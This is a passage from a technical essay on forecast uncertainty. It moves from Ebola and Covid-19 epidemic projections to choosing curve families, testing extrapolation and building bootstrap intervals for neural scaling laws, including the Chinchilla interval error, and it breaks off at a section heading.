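The same model had done well over short periods. Meltzer and colleagues fitted it to data up to late August and compared it with the latest counts available. It was 8.8 per cent too high for Liberia 11 days ahead and 7.6 per cent too low for Sierra Leone 16 days ahead. The January projection reached about 145 days ahead. Accuracy at two weeks was very little evidence that this projection would be accurate, because curves of quite different shapes would have passed the same test. Meltzer and colleagues warned that behaviour might change and suggested that limiting projections to shorter periods, such as three months, might be more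 appropriate.

Other groups made the same kind of error. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* forecast that the epidemic would keep worsening through 31 December 2014, whereas Chowell and colleagues place the peak in the fortieth week of the year, around the start of October. Chretien, Riley and George (2015) reviewed 66 modelling studies in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*. Of the 22 forecasts they found that assumed no new response measures, 18 were too high. Forecast error rose by 29 per cent for each extra week ahead that was forecast and fell by 14 per cent for each week later in the epidemic that the forecast was made. It was 90 per cent lower in forecasts that restrained growth, for example with a decay term or uneven contact between groups. The number of parameters in a model made no significant difference.

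The 90 per cent figure comes from comparing forecasts of a single epidemic that slowed down, so any method that built in a slowdown was likely to look good. The same methods would have done worse in an epidemic that sped up.

CDC replied that the January figure had never been a prediction. Its *Questions and Answers* (2015) explains that the September estimates showed what could happen if nobody acted to slow the disease. By January there were new treatment units, safer burials and large changes in people's behaviour. Meltzer and colleagues had also written in the original paper that the higher projections would become very unlikely once governments put the planned measures in place.

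This is a fair reply, but it accounts for only part of the gap. EbolaResponse had projected about 23,000 cases in Liberia by 31 October 2014 without further action, and the country reported 6,525. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) estimated that isolating and caring for patients from 23 September onwards prevented 9,097 cases, about 55 per cent of the difference. The remainder could reflect changes in behaviour outside treatment centres, a slowdown before 23 September, or a growth law that was wrong from the start. Washington and Meltzer also used EbolaResponse to estimate the prevented cases, so their figure is not an independent check on the model.

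There is some evidence that the growth law was wrong. Chowell and colleagues point out that growth in Guéckédou, where the epidemic probably began, was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. They attribute this to people changing their behaviour unprompted and to infections clustering within families. But the interval for p in Guéckédou extends to 1.0, which is exponential growth, so data from this one district cannot establish that the growth law was wrong.

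Another defence is that the projection was useful. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of CDC's part in the response, credits the agency's worst-case scenarios with helping to stimulate global action, and Chowell and colleagues agree that such estimates probably had this effect. That may well be right, and a warning that leads people to prevent the outcome has succeeded, but this gives no reason to trust the number. Because the projection's main condition did not hold, nobody can check it against events, and only the short-range comparisons test the method directly. Chowell and colleagues conclude that early forecasts reaching more than a few weeks ahead are better treated as scenarios.

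### Why cumulative counts make intervals too narrow

King and colleagues traced one source of overconfidence in outbreak forecasts to a common habit, which is to fit a deterministic curve to the running total of cases. (A deterministic model has no chance in it, so the same parameters always give the same epidemic.)

They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of measurement noise, using a model in which chance affects who infects whom. They then fitted the deterministic version of the model to the weekly counts and to the running totals, and estimated the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. Both fits gave about the right R₀ on average, but with running totals the 99 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25 per cent of the time.

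Three faults combine to produce this result. First, the errors in successive totals are correlated. If each weekly count has its own random error, the total for week 11 contains all ten earlier errors plus one new one, so its error has a correlation of 0.95 with that of the week before. Ordinary least squares assumes independent errors, so it counts nearly the same evidence twice. Second, running totals are smooth, so the fitted curve passes close to them and the fit greatly underestimates the measurement noise. Third, a deterministic curve leaves out chance in transmission. A few extra infections in week three lead to more in week six, so the real spread of outcomes widens with time much faster than the model's.

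Chretien and colleagues compared 16 interval estimates of R₀ for individual countries from published work on Ebola, and found that the median interval was about 85 per cent narrower where modellers had used cumulative counts. This difference is in the direction that King and colleagues' simulation predicts, but only eight publications supplied the estimates, and narrowness alone does not prove that an interval is wrong.

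King and colleagues recommend fitting raw counts with a stochastic model, which includes chance in transmission. This widens the forecast range and makes a poor fit easier to detect. They simulated outbreaks from their fitted Ebola model and compared them with the real case reports. For Guinea, Liberia and the region as a whole, the real counts varied much more smoothly from week to week than the simulated ones, so they concluded that the model was missing something. A deterministic fit to running totals would have hidden this, since almost any smooth rising curve comes close to a running total.

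### Why nobody can locate a turning point beforehand

The generalized-growth model has no peak, so it cannot predict when an epidemic will turn. Models that do have a peak face another problem, which *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) examined during Spain's first Covid-19 wave. Its model adds confinement to the standard one. Susceptible people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another, and the balance between these rates determines the long-run outcome. If confinement is strong enough, cases peak and decline. If it is slightly too weak, growth slows for a while and then settles into a slower exponential phase, which lasts until too few susceptible people remain to sustain it.

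The curve bends downwards in both cases, and for weeks the two curves are almost identical. This follows from the formula and one of the parameter sets that Castro and colleagues used. If 0.7 per cent of confined people leave confinement each day, cases never peak under confinement and eventually grow by about 2 per cent a day. If 0.2 per cent leave, cases peak about two months after confinement begins. Yet 18 days into confinement, the two epidemics differ by less than 8 per cent in active cases, and are growing by about 13 per cent a day in the first case and 12 per cent in the second.

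Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. The posterior distribution gave a 26 per cent chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak, and the 95 per cent band included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Spain's peak came around 18 April. That does not refute the forecast, since events with a 26 per cent chance happen quite often and the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

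Even with complete, noise-free data generated by the model itself, the forecasts varied widely, and adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Three weeks after the peak, the date when Spain would fall below 1,000 active cases was still uncertain by about three months. In the Toronto outbreak, the SARS study could identify turning points only five to ten days after they happened.

Castro and colleagues open their abstract with "No, they can't", which is stronger than their results justify. They produced a usable probability, and independent evidence about the unknown rates, such as mobile-phone data on how many people were staying at home, could have sharpened it. Their argument against false precision is more convincing. A logistic curve levels off whatever the data, so an analyst who fits one to an epidemic whose growth is slowing will get a peak, and perhaps a narrow interval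 for its date, whether or not a peak is coming.

### What carries over to scaling curves

The first rule is to leave the shape parameter free. Analysts usually do this for the exponent in a scaling law, but they tend to fix the loss floor, which narrows the interval just as fixing p = 1 does. The parallel is closer for trends over calendar time, where assuming a constant doubling time is the same as assuming p = 1. An analyst can test that assumption by fitting p and checking whether the interval excludes other values. With a dozen data points it often won't, and the forecast should then be wide enough to cover the values of p that remain plausible. Pooling several model families to get more points is risky because, as the Ebola totals showed, the combined curve can have a shape that none of its parts has.

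Analysts need to account for correlated errors wherever one measurement contains another. If a laboratory records the loss at 20 points during a single training run, all 20 numbers share one random starting point and one learning-rate schedule. Treating them as independent observations repeats the mistake of fitting running totals. So does fitting a chart of the best score to date, since each record stays on the chart until some model beats it. Analysts should fit separate runs or separate models, or include the correlation in the error model.

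As in the 100-case example, a shorter horizon helps because plausible curves agree near the data and separate further out. No fixed number of orders of magnitude of compute is safe to extrapolate across. A practical limit is the point where curves that fit the small runs about equally well begin to differ by more than the decision can tolerate. Beyond that point, the result is a scenario and should be reported with its conditions, such as an unchanged training recipe and supply of data.

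Some of the epidemiologists' lessons do not transfer to AI. Damping the growth improved Ebola forecasts because frightened people and governments acted to stop the disease, but nothing comparable consistently slows AI trends. Success can attract more investment, and in the OpenAI figures that Cotra and colleagues analysed, pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. Damping an AI forecast by habit therefore adds a bias, and the usual restriction of p to 1 or less would rule out faster-than-exponential growth.

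Whether a forecast needs a stochastic growth model also depends on the variable on the horizontal axis. A fixed curve with independent noise is a reasonable starting point for loss against compute, because one training run does not cause the next. Progress over calendar time is more like an outbreak, because each generation of models builds on the last and a chance discovery can affect every later generation.

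The same distinction determines when CDC's defence applies. Publishing a forecast of the loss at 10²⁴ FLOPs does not change the loss a given recipe reaches, so if a laboratory trains the model as planned and the forecast is wrong, it cannot blame an intervention. A forecast of what AI will do by 2030 may lead companies to spend more or governments to restrict them, so forecasters who want to use CDC's defence would need to state in advance which of those responses they had assumed.

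## Choosing the curve, and what happens when it is the wrong one

An analyst fitting a scaling law has to choose a family of curves before estimating any constants, and the usual interval formulas assume that this choice is correct. The wrong family can fit the existing data well and still fail when extrapolated. Exponential curves fitted to early outbreaks, for example, matched the case counts for weeks before they failed.

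### The candidate curves

Most published fits to a single input use one of the five families below. Here x is whatever the experimenter scales (compute, parameters or data), and L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses at random.

| Family | Formula | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | L = A·x^(−α) | 2 |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + A·x^(−α) | 3 |
| Shifted power law | L = A·(1/x + γ)^α | 3 |
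| Initial-plateau law | (L − E)/(L₀ − L)^s = A·x^(−α) | 4, if L₀ is known |
| Broken power law (one break) | L = E + A·x^(−α)·(1 + (x/b)^(1/f))^(−cf) | 6 |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed the initial-plateau law and tested it against the three simpler ones. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed the broken law in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*.

A pure power law falls towards zero for ever, and adding E stops it at a floor. The shifted law also levels off, at A·γ^α, but it gets there differently. Once x is well above 1/γ, its gap to the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/x, whatever α is. In the power law with a floor, the gap shrinks as x^(−α), which is much slower for typical exponents. (Some researchers add a constant to x itself, which flattens the start of the curve and not the end.)

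The initial-plateau law describes a model that at first does little better than guessing, then improves, then approaches its floor. With s = 0 it reduces to the power law with a floor. With s = 1 it can be solved for the loss:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = A·x^(−α)

Bryant and Liu use the same expression but make h a sum of terms for model size, training length and overfitting. Unlike the floor, L₀ doesn't need to be fitted, since it depends only on the number of possible tokens. For 32,000 possible tokens, it is 10.37 nats.

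In this version of the curve, the slope of the reducible loss on log-log axes is −α(L₀ − L)/(L₀ − E), which gets steeper as the loss falls. With a floor of 1.80, the local exponent is 77 per cent of α at a loss of 3.80 and 88 per cent at a loss of 2.80. If the curve is right, a language model can be far better than guessing while its local exponent is still rising towards α.

The broken power law lets the slope change at a fitted point b. When x is well below b, the last bracket is close to 1 and the slope of the reducible loss is −α. When x is well above b, the bracket approaches (x/b)^(−c), so the slope becomes −(α + c). The constant f sets how sharp the change is. Each further break multiplies the reducible loss by another bracket with three more constants. A negative c can make the curve rise, so the formula can describe double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises and falls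 again with scale.

### What happens when the floor is missing

Suppose the true loss is 1.8 + 1.2·x^(−0.35), with x measured in multiples of the smallest run. The loss is 3.00 at x = 1 and 2.34 at x = 10. A pure power law through those two noise-free points has an exponent of 0.109. It predicts a loss of 1.82 at x = 100, where the true loss is 2.04, and 1.42 at x = 1,000, where it is 1.91. Beyond about x = 110, it predicts losses below 1.8, which no model on the true curve can reach.

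The flattening local slope is the warning sign. On log-log axes, the total loss has a slope of −0.109 over the first decade, −0.059 over the second and −0.029 over the third, whereas a true power law would have the same slope in all three.

The flattening is easy to miss over a short range. A run at x = 3.2, halfway between the first two, would have a loss 0.045 nats below the pure power law. If each run has random noise of 0.03 nats, the standard error of that gap is about 0.037 nats, so three runs would often be too few to detect it.

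The same error appears in real data. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues extrapolated the losses of five language models, the pure power law's errors were 9 to 25 times as large as those of the power law with a floor.

### Why a good fit leaves the forecast open

A curve can contain a feature that has no measurable effect on the small runs. For example, a broken power law might have its break at ten times the scale of the largest run, with f = 0.2 and a slope change of c = 0.3. The break then changes the reducible loss at the largest run by less than one part in a million. At 100 times the scale of the break, the reducible loss is a quarter of what it would be without the break. Even thousands of runs below the break could not distinguish this curve from one without it.

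A flat stretch is ambiguous for the same reason. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that the loss may have reached its floor or may be on a plateau before a sharp fall. Comparing the loss with the guessing level settles some cases, because a loss stuck near ln 32,000 is clearly not at its floor. The comparison doesn't help when the plateau lies between the guessing level and the floor.

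Caballero and colleagues tested how close to a break the data must come before a fit can predict the curve beyond it. They trained a small network to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of different sizes and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size. The curve turned sharply downwards at around 415 training examples. The broken law predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, it needed points up to about 415. The researchers conclude that no current method can extrapolate beyond a sharp break that lies far enough past the data.

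Even without a break, a close fit can hide a wrong shape. *Skaling* reports that the Chinchilla form accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in loss within one grid of training runs. It then missed three much larger runs by an average of 5.2 per cent. The paper's alternative has one extra constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Setting k = 1 gives the Chinchilla form. Other values make the benefit of more data depend on model size. Fitting k gave a value of 0.31 and cut the average miss to 0.7 per cent. On a second grid the improvement was slight, from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent.

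Changing the curve also changed the floor, from 1.75 to 1.14 on the first grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the second. None of the runs was large enough for its loss to level off, so the data left the usual trade-off between floor and slope unresolved, and *Skaling* does not interpret the 0.03 as evidence that the floor has almost vanished. A published floor therefore depends partly on the formula used to fit it.

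In-sample fit can still rule out curves that are badly wrong. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares a power law plus a floor with an exponential decay plus a floor, which has the same number of constants. When the amount of data varied, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller. That is good evidence against exponential decay, but the families in the table are much harder to tell apart.

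### Choosing by extrapolation error

In 2022 Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argued that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it predicts runs left out of the fit, rather than how well it matches the runs used to fit it. They had found that the exponent that best fitted their image classifier's results did not give the best predictions. To compare scaling laws this way, they released a benchmark of 90 tasks, mostly in image classification. For most tasks they fitted each curve to the lower half of the range of x and tested it on the upper half.

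The initial-plateau law gave the best predictions on more than 70 per cent of the image tasks. It did about as well as the power law with a floor on language modelling, and tied with the shifted law on a set of other language tasks. Later that year, Caballero and colleagues tested the broken law on the same benchmark. It gave the best predictions on 75 per cent of the language tasks and 69 per cent of the image tasks, compared with 14 per cent of the image tasks for the initial-plateau law.

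Lee and colleagues later refitted all five families and reported average errors. An error of 0.04 in this table means predictions were typically off by about 4 per cent.

| Family | Image tasks | Language tasks | Large language-model collection | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| Power law with a floor | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| Shifted power law | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.133 |
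| Initial-plateau law | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Broken power law | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |

The broken law's many wins on image tasks translate into almost no advantage in average error, which suggests that when it misses, it misses badly. On the collection of 192 language-model curves it was the worst of the five, behind even the pure power law. On double descent it was clearly the best, because none of the others can rise and then fall. (The floor law's figure for the language-model collection leaves out a few fits that failed.)

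The choice of inputs also matters, because a flexible curve in one variable cannot make up for a missing second variable. Bryant and Liu fitted the initial-plateau law and a two-break law to nine sets of runs, using only the amount of data as the input. On seven of the nine, both laws predicted the runs that used the most compute less accurately than the Chinchilla form did, which also includes model size.

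A forecaster who will scale up at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters may not need a formula that covers every combination of the two. *Skaling* also tests a plain power law with a floor, fitted separately to each ratio. For ratios of 10 to 40, its predictions for the largest runs were off by 0.77 per cent on average, compared with 0.88 per cent for the paper's own formula and 3.47 per cent for the Chinchilla form.

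Most of these tests extrapolate only a short distance. Holding out the upper half of the range tests a prediction over a factor of two, while a forecast for a frontier model may cover a factor of a thousand. Caballero and colleagues show some much longer extrapolations, one over a factor of more than 100,000, but these are individual examples, not benchmark averages.

### Unified Neural Scaling Laws

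The current extension of the broken law handles several inputs at once. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, build it in layers. The core is a product of powers of all the inputs, such as parameters, dataset size and training steps, multiplied by brackets like those of the broken law:

K = A·∏xᵢ^(−αᵢ) · ∏ⱼ(1 + (∏xᵢ^(cᵢⱼ)/bⱼ)^(1/fⱼ))^(−fⱼ)

A break is now a boundary, the set of points where ∏xᵢ^(cᵢⱼ) equals bⱼ, so the dataset size at which the slope changes can depend on model size. The law also adds a separate term for each input that can become a bottleneck, much as the Chinchilla form has one term for parameters and one for data.

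The next layer caps the sum R at M by replacing it with 1/(1/R + 1/M), which is close to R when R is small and close to M when R is large. This has the same algebraic form as h/(1 + h) above. Further terms increase the loss when a model overfits or when a setting such as the learning rate is too high, and a final constant sets the floor.

The new law gave the best extrapolations on 14 of 23 image tasks (61 per cent) and 8 of 9 language tasks (89 per cent). On the training runs from the original Chinchilla work, its error was 0.004, compared with 0.017 for the Chinchilla form. Some of the alternatives it was tested against were weak. On the image tasks, an extension of the Chinchilla form to repeated data had errors of 0.2 to 1.05, while the new law's errors were all below 0.05. The stronger alternatives were three simplified versions of the new law, one of which gave the best extrapolations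 on five of the image tasks.

An outside test was less favourable. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how a scene will change when a robot acts. They fitted four curves to the errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters, then used the curves to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. One of the curves was a second-order power law, E + A·C^(α − γ ln C), whose slope changes steadily with the logarithm of compute.

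| Curve | Miss on real-robot data (×10⁻³) | Miss on simulated data (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Broken power law, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Unified law, one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |

On the simulated data, the unified law did worse than the plain power law with a floor, but compute was the only input, so the test did not use the feature the law was designed for. The estimated floor again depended on the curve. It was 0.171 with the second-order law and 0.075 with the plain law.

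The second-order law may not be the true curve, despite its success. On the real-robot data, its fitted local exponent rises from 0.22 at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 0.43 at 10²² FLOPs. Below about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a twentieth of the compute used in the smallest run, the formula implies that more compute makes the model worse. Zholus and colleagues chose the law because it had the lowest error on the two largest model sizes, so that error is probably a little lower than it would be on fresh runs.

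A more general problem is that most comparisons come from researchers proposing a curve, and their own curve usually does best. Bryant and Liu's formula had the lowest error in 16 of their 18 tests. Five months later, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) found that its own formula predicted better than theirs on held-out runs with only twice the compute of the largest run in the fit. Researchers may choose datasets that suit their curve, or take more care in fitting it. Lee and colleagues' comparison of the five older families is useful partly because they had proposed none of them.

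### Do flexible curves overfit?

An obvious objection is that a curve with enough constants can fit anything, including the noise, and will then extrapolate badly. Caballero and colleagues accept that a broken law with enough segments can follow any smooth curve, and there is evidence of poor extrapolation too. The broken law came last on Lee and colleagues' language-model curves. *Skaling* tested a nine-constant formula called Farseer, whose errors for larger datasets were two to three times those of the five-constant Chinchilla form. Part of that gap may be due to the difficulty of fitting nine constants rather than to the formula itself.

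But the number of constants in a curve is a poor guide to how well it extrapolates. The broken law has twice as many as the plain power law with a floor, yet it predicted the larger robot models better. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* provides stronger evidence. With enough breaks, its full law and three cut-down versions can all approximate the same set of curves, but the full law extrapolated best on most tasks. It differs from the others in how it builds in expected behaviour, such as a ceiling at the level of random guessing and a separate limit for each input.

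A scaling law with too few constants produces narrow intervals and stable estimates, so it looks reliable even when its shape is wrong. The uncertainty in a more flexible law tends to be easier to see, because its forecasts change a lot when the analyst removes a training run.

An extra constant is worth adding only if it improves predictions. Caballero and colleagues (2022) suggest setting aside the largest few runs in the fitting data, fitting the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keeping the number that best predicts the runs set aside. Fixing L₀ at its known value leaves one fewer constant to fit. A one-break law has six constants, so six or seven runs are too few to fit it unless they are very precise. Caballero and colleagues did get accurate forecasts from seven model sizes on some tasks, but they say many other tasks would need considerably more because results varied so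 much between runs.

### A procedure for choosing

Suppose an analyst has five runs, evenly spaced on a log scale from x = 1 to x = 100, whose losses lie on the true curve from the earlier example. The analyst does not know this curve and begins by fitting several families of curves to the runs, using the same measure of error for each.

The next step is to drop the smallest run, refit, and repeat to see whether the exponent changes. The pure power law gives an exponent of 0.083 when fitted to all five runs, 0.070 without the smallest, and 0.059 without the smallest two. With a floor in the formula, the exponent is 0.35 in every fit. An exponent that keeps falling as runs are dropped suggests that the formula is missing a floor. If the formula already has a floor and the exponent keeps rising, the smallest runs may still be near the guessing level.

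Alabdulmohsin and colleagues demonstrated the second case with a simulated classification problem whose floor they knew. The power law with a floor extrapolated accurately only after they removed all the small-sample points from the early part of the curve. The initial-plateau law extrapolated accurately with or without those points.

Dropping runs also makes the estimates noisier, so a drift smaller than the exponent's standard error means little. If the floor is estimated too, only a large drift will be detectable.

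The analyst should then plot the residuals, the gaps between the runs and the fitted curve. For the pure power law these are +3.0, −1.7, −2.9, −1.2 and +2.8 per cent, from the smallest run to the largest. Positive gaps at both ends and negative ones in the middle mean that the true relation bends more than the fitted one, since random noise would mix the signs. The curve still accounts for 97 per cent of the variation in log loss, so a summary statistic would not have revealed the problem. With two inputs, the analyst should plot residuals against both. In *Skaling*, the Chinchilla form's errors were small in the middle of the grid and grew towards the corners. They had one sign where models were large for their data and the opposite sign where models were small for it.

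The forecast should include every curve family that passes these checks. In the five-run example, with noise of about 0.03 nats per run, the pure power law fails and two other families pass.

| Curve fitted to the five runs | Largest residual (nats) | Forecast at x = 1,000 | Forecast at x = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 0.09 | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| Shifted power law | 0.02 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
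| Power law with a floor (the true curve) | 0.00 | 1.91 | 1.85 |

The shifted law has the wrong shape, but its residuals are smaller than the noise. One more run at twice the largest scale would hardly help, because the two surviving curves differ there by only 0.03 nats. At x = 10,000 they differ by 0.14 nats, and the laboratory's forecast should be at least that wide, however narrow the interval around each curve. (A Bayesian forecast can weight the families by plausibility, and the same choice arises between rival growth curves for time horizons.)

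This range covers only the curves the analyst tried. It does not account for a sharp break beyond the largest run, such as the one in OpenAI's pretraining losses in 2026, because the small runs contain no information about where such a break would occur or how much the slope would change.

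## Bootstrap intervals and how they come out too narrow

Once an analyst has chosen a curve, a bootstrap is a convenient way to put an interval around its forecast. It needs no formula for the standard error, so it can be applied as easily to a six-constant curve as to a straight line. But it can fail without any obvious sign. The bootstrap interval published with the Chinchilla law, the best-known scaling law for language models, was about 50 times too narrow, and two years passed before a replication explained why.

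### Three ways to make the artificial data

Every bootstrap refits the curve to many artificial datasets and takes the middle 95 per cent of the resulting forecasts as the interval. The three main procedures differ in how they generate those datasets.

To resample runs:

1. Draw n runs at random from the n real ones, putting each back before the next draw.
2. Refit the curve to the runs drawn, counting any run drawn twice as two runs.
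3. Record the forecast and repeat.

Resampling whole runs requires the fewest assumptions. The runs have to be independent, but the noise can be larger at small scales than at large ones, because each loss stays paired with its own compute. The procedure needs many runs, however. With ten, the largest run is missing from 35 per cent of the resamples, and those refits have to extrapolate further than the original fit does.

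To resample residuals:

1. Fit the curve to the real runs and note each run's residual.
2. Give every run a new loss, made of the fitted value at its scale plus a residual drawn at random from the whole set.
3. Refit, record the forecast and repeat.

When residuals are resampled, every refit covers the full range of scales, which suits an experiment where the laboratory chose the scales in advance. But the method assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the noise is the same size at every scale, since a residual from the smallest run may be added to the fitted value for the largest.

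The parametric bootstrap is the usual choice for epidemic curves. The first four steps below follow Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023), in *A MATLAB toolbox to fit and forecast growth trajectories*:

1. Fit a growth model to the reported case counts.
2. Simulate new counts around the fitted curve, drawing each from a chosen error distribution (normal, Poisson, or negative binomial, which allows more scatter than Poisson).
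3. Refit the model to the simulated counts.
4. Run the refitted curve forward to the forecast date.
5. Add a random draw of observation noise, then repeat from step 2.

Chowell and colleagues use 300 simulated datasets and take their 95 per cent "prediction interval" from the percentiles of the refitted curves. This amounts to stopping at step 4, which gives a confidence interval for the curve. A range for the next reported count also requires step 5. If the curve predicts 100 cases, Poisson noise alone has a standard deviation of ten.

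For a scaling law, the simulated data would be fitted losses plus noise. The parametric bootstrap can work with few runs, but the analyst has to supply the size and shape of the noise, and repeated training runs are the best source for both. Estimating the noise from data that follow a trend can overstate it and make the interval too wide. One option in the toolbox groups the case counts (seven days at a time, for example), divides the variance in each group by its mean, and averages the results. If cases rise smoothly from 100 by 10 per cent a day, the first week gives a ratio of 5.7 with no noise, whereas Poisson noise around a constant level would give 1.

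Small samples usually make bootstrap intervals too narrow. Fitting pulls the curve towards the data, so the residuals are smaller than the true noise. Percentile intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the estimated noise level, which the t distribution allows for. The combined effect on a residual bootstrap is easy to calculate when the formula is linear in its constants.

| Runs | Fitted constants | Width of bootstrap interval, compared with the t interval |
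|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 29% |
| 7 | 3 | 53% |
| 10 | 2 | 76% |
| 240 | 5 | 98% |

Fitting k constants to n runs makes the residuals smaller, on average, than the true errors. Dividing each residual by √(1 − k/n) corrects this. The intervals are also too narrow because they don't account for uncertainty in the estimated noise level. To correct that, the bootstrap can be used only to get a standard error, which is then multiplied by the t value to give the interval's half-width.

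### Why checkpoints are not extra runs

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Saving 20 checkpoints from one run takes far less compute than training 20 models, but their errors are correlated. Resampling their losses one by one ignores this correlation and makes the bootstrap interval too narrow. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of m checkpoints is only as precise as the average of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent observations. With 20 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1 observations. Counting them as 20 independent observations would make the standard error of the average more than four times too small.

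Checkpoints can still improve the fitted curve. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cites work by Choshen and colleagues, who found that fits to intermediate checkpoints were substantially more accurate than fits to finished models alone. *Universal scaling law* goes further and fits whole training curves jointly, on the grounds that models trained at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters share one curve. The benefit is less dependable in Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, where adding checkpoints sometimes made the fit more stable and sometimes did not, depending on the analyst's other choices. A better estimate is no reason to treat the checkpoints as independent, however. The safe procedure is to resample whole runs, each with all its checkpoints. (METR does something similar with its time-horizon data, resampling groups of related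 tasks before individual ones.)

Resampling whole runs does not remove the bias from using losses measured mid-run, because that bias affects every resample in the same way. Laboratories lower the learning rate over a run according to a schedule, and a model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ends at that point. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argue that earlier researchers used such mid-run losses and so underestimated what models could learn from less data.

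### The Chinchilla interval

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find out how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. They estimated the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, where N is the best number of parameters for a compute budget C. If a = 0.5, model size and data should grow at the same rate.

The exponent follows from the loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. For a fixed budget, D = C/(6N), so a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which is the point where a slightly larger model gains exactly as much as the lost tokens cost. Substituting for D gives

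a = β/(α + β)

They estimated a in three ways, with 80 per cent intervals.

| Method | Estimate of a | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along the training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 |
| Parabola fitted at each compute budget | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 |
| Loss formula fitted to all the runs | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 |

The third interval should have looked suspicious because it excludes the other two estimates and even its own point estimate, which is 0.4565 when calculated from the unrounded exponents. The first interval may also be too narrow, because that method picks the best model at each of 1,500 compute values interpolated from the same training curves, and results at neighbouring values are far from independent.

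In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a figure in the original paper. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and dropped five that had unusually high losses and very few tokens for the size of the model. They fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs and to 4,000 resamples of them. The estimate of a was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

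That standard error implies an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide, compared with 0.001 in the original. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval 50 times narrower would require 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. The original study probably had fewer than 500.

The cause was that the original fitting code minimised the average of the Huber loss over the runs instead of the sum. The Huber loss is a measure of error that gives less weight to outliers. With more than 400 runs, averaging made the objective, and every improvement in it, more than 400 times smaller. The optimiser was set to stop when its progress fell below a fixed threshold, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors has confirmed this explanation.

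The same fault produced the narrow interval. Each refit in the bootstrap began at a starting point, moved a little and stopped. The refits agreed because they had barely moved, and the interval measured how far the optimiser travelled before giving up. (The resampling might have added to the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 80 per cent of the dataset each time, and if they drew without replacement, the spread of the refits would be only half the true standard error. That is a small fault next to a factor of 50.)

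Early stopping is most likely when changing some combination of the constants hardly affects the fit, which is also when an accurate interval would be wide. Kricheli and colleagues checked whether the mix of model sizes and token counts in 24 published scaling-law designs could separate A from B well, and in 13 it could not. A very narrow interval for A or B from such a design is more likely to reflect a problem with the fitting than a precise estimate.

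A simple test is to start the optimiser from several different starting points. When Li and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data starting from the published constants, they got almost the published fit back. Searching from 4,500 starting points produced a different fit with a lower error. Readers often can't tell whether researchers ran this test, because 23 of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed do not describe the optimisation method.

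### What rounding did

Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla paper prints the data exponent β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. The difference matters because the formula raises the number of tokens to this power. At 100 billion tokens, lowering the exponent by 0.0049 multiplies the data term by (10¹¹)^0.0049, or 1.13. The term rises from 0.30 to 0.34 nats, so the printed constants give predicted losses that are too high.

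Restoring the digits lost to rounding closes about 87 per cent of the gap in log-likelihood (a measure of how well a formula fits) between the printed constants and the refitted ones. The rest comes from the optimiser. This smaller error matters more for planning, because the unrounded constants still give the wrong division between parameters and data.

Published exponents therefore need more digits than their standard errors would suggest. The standard error of β is 0.02, but the errors in β and B are correlated, so rounding one without adjusting the other changes the fitted data term. At 100 billion tokens, rounding β to three decimal places could still shift that term by about 1.3 per cent, and rounding it to four places by about 0.13 per cent.

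### What the error does to a larger model

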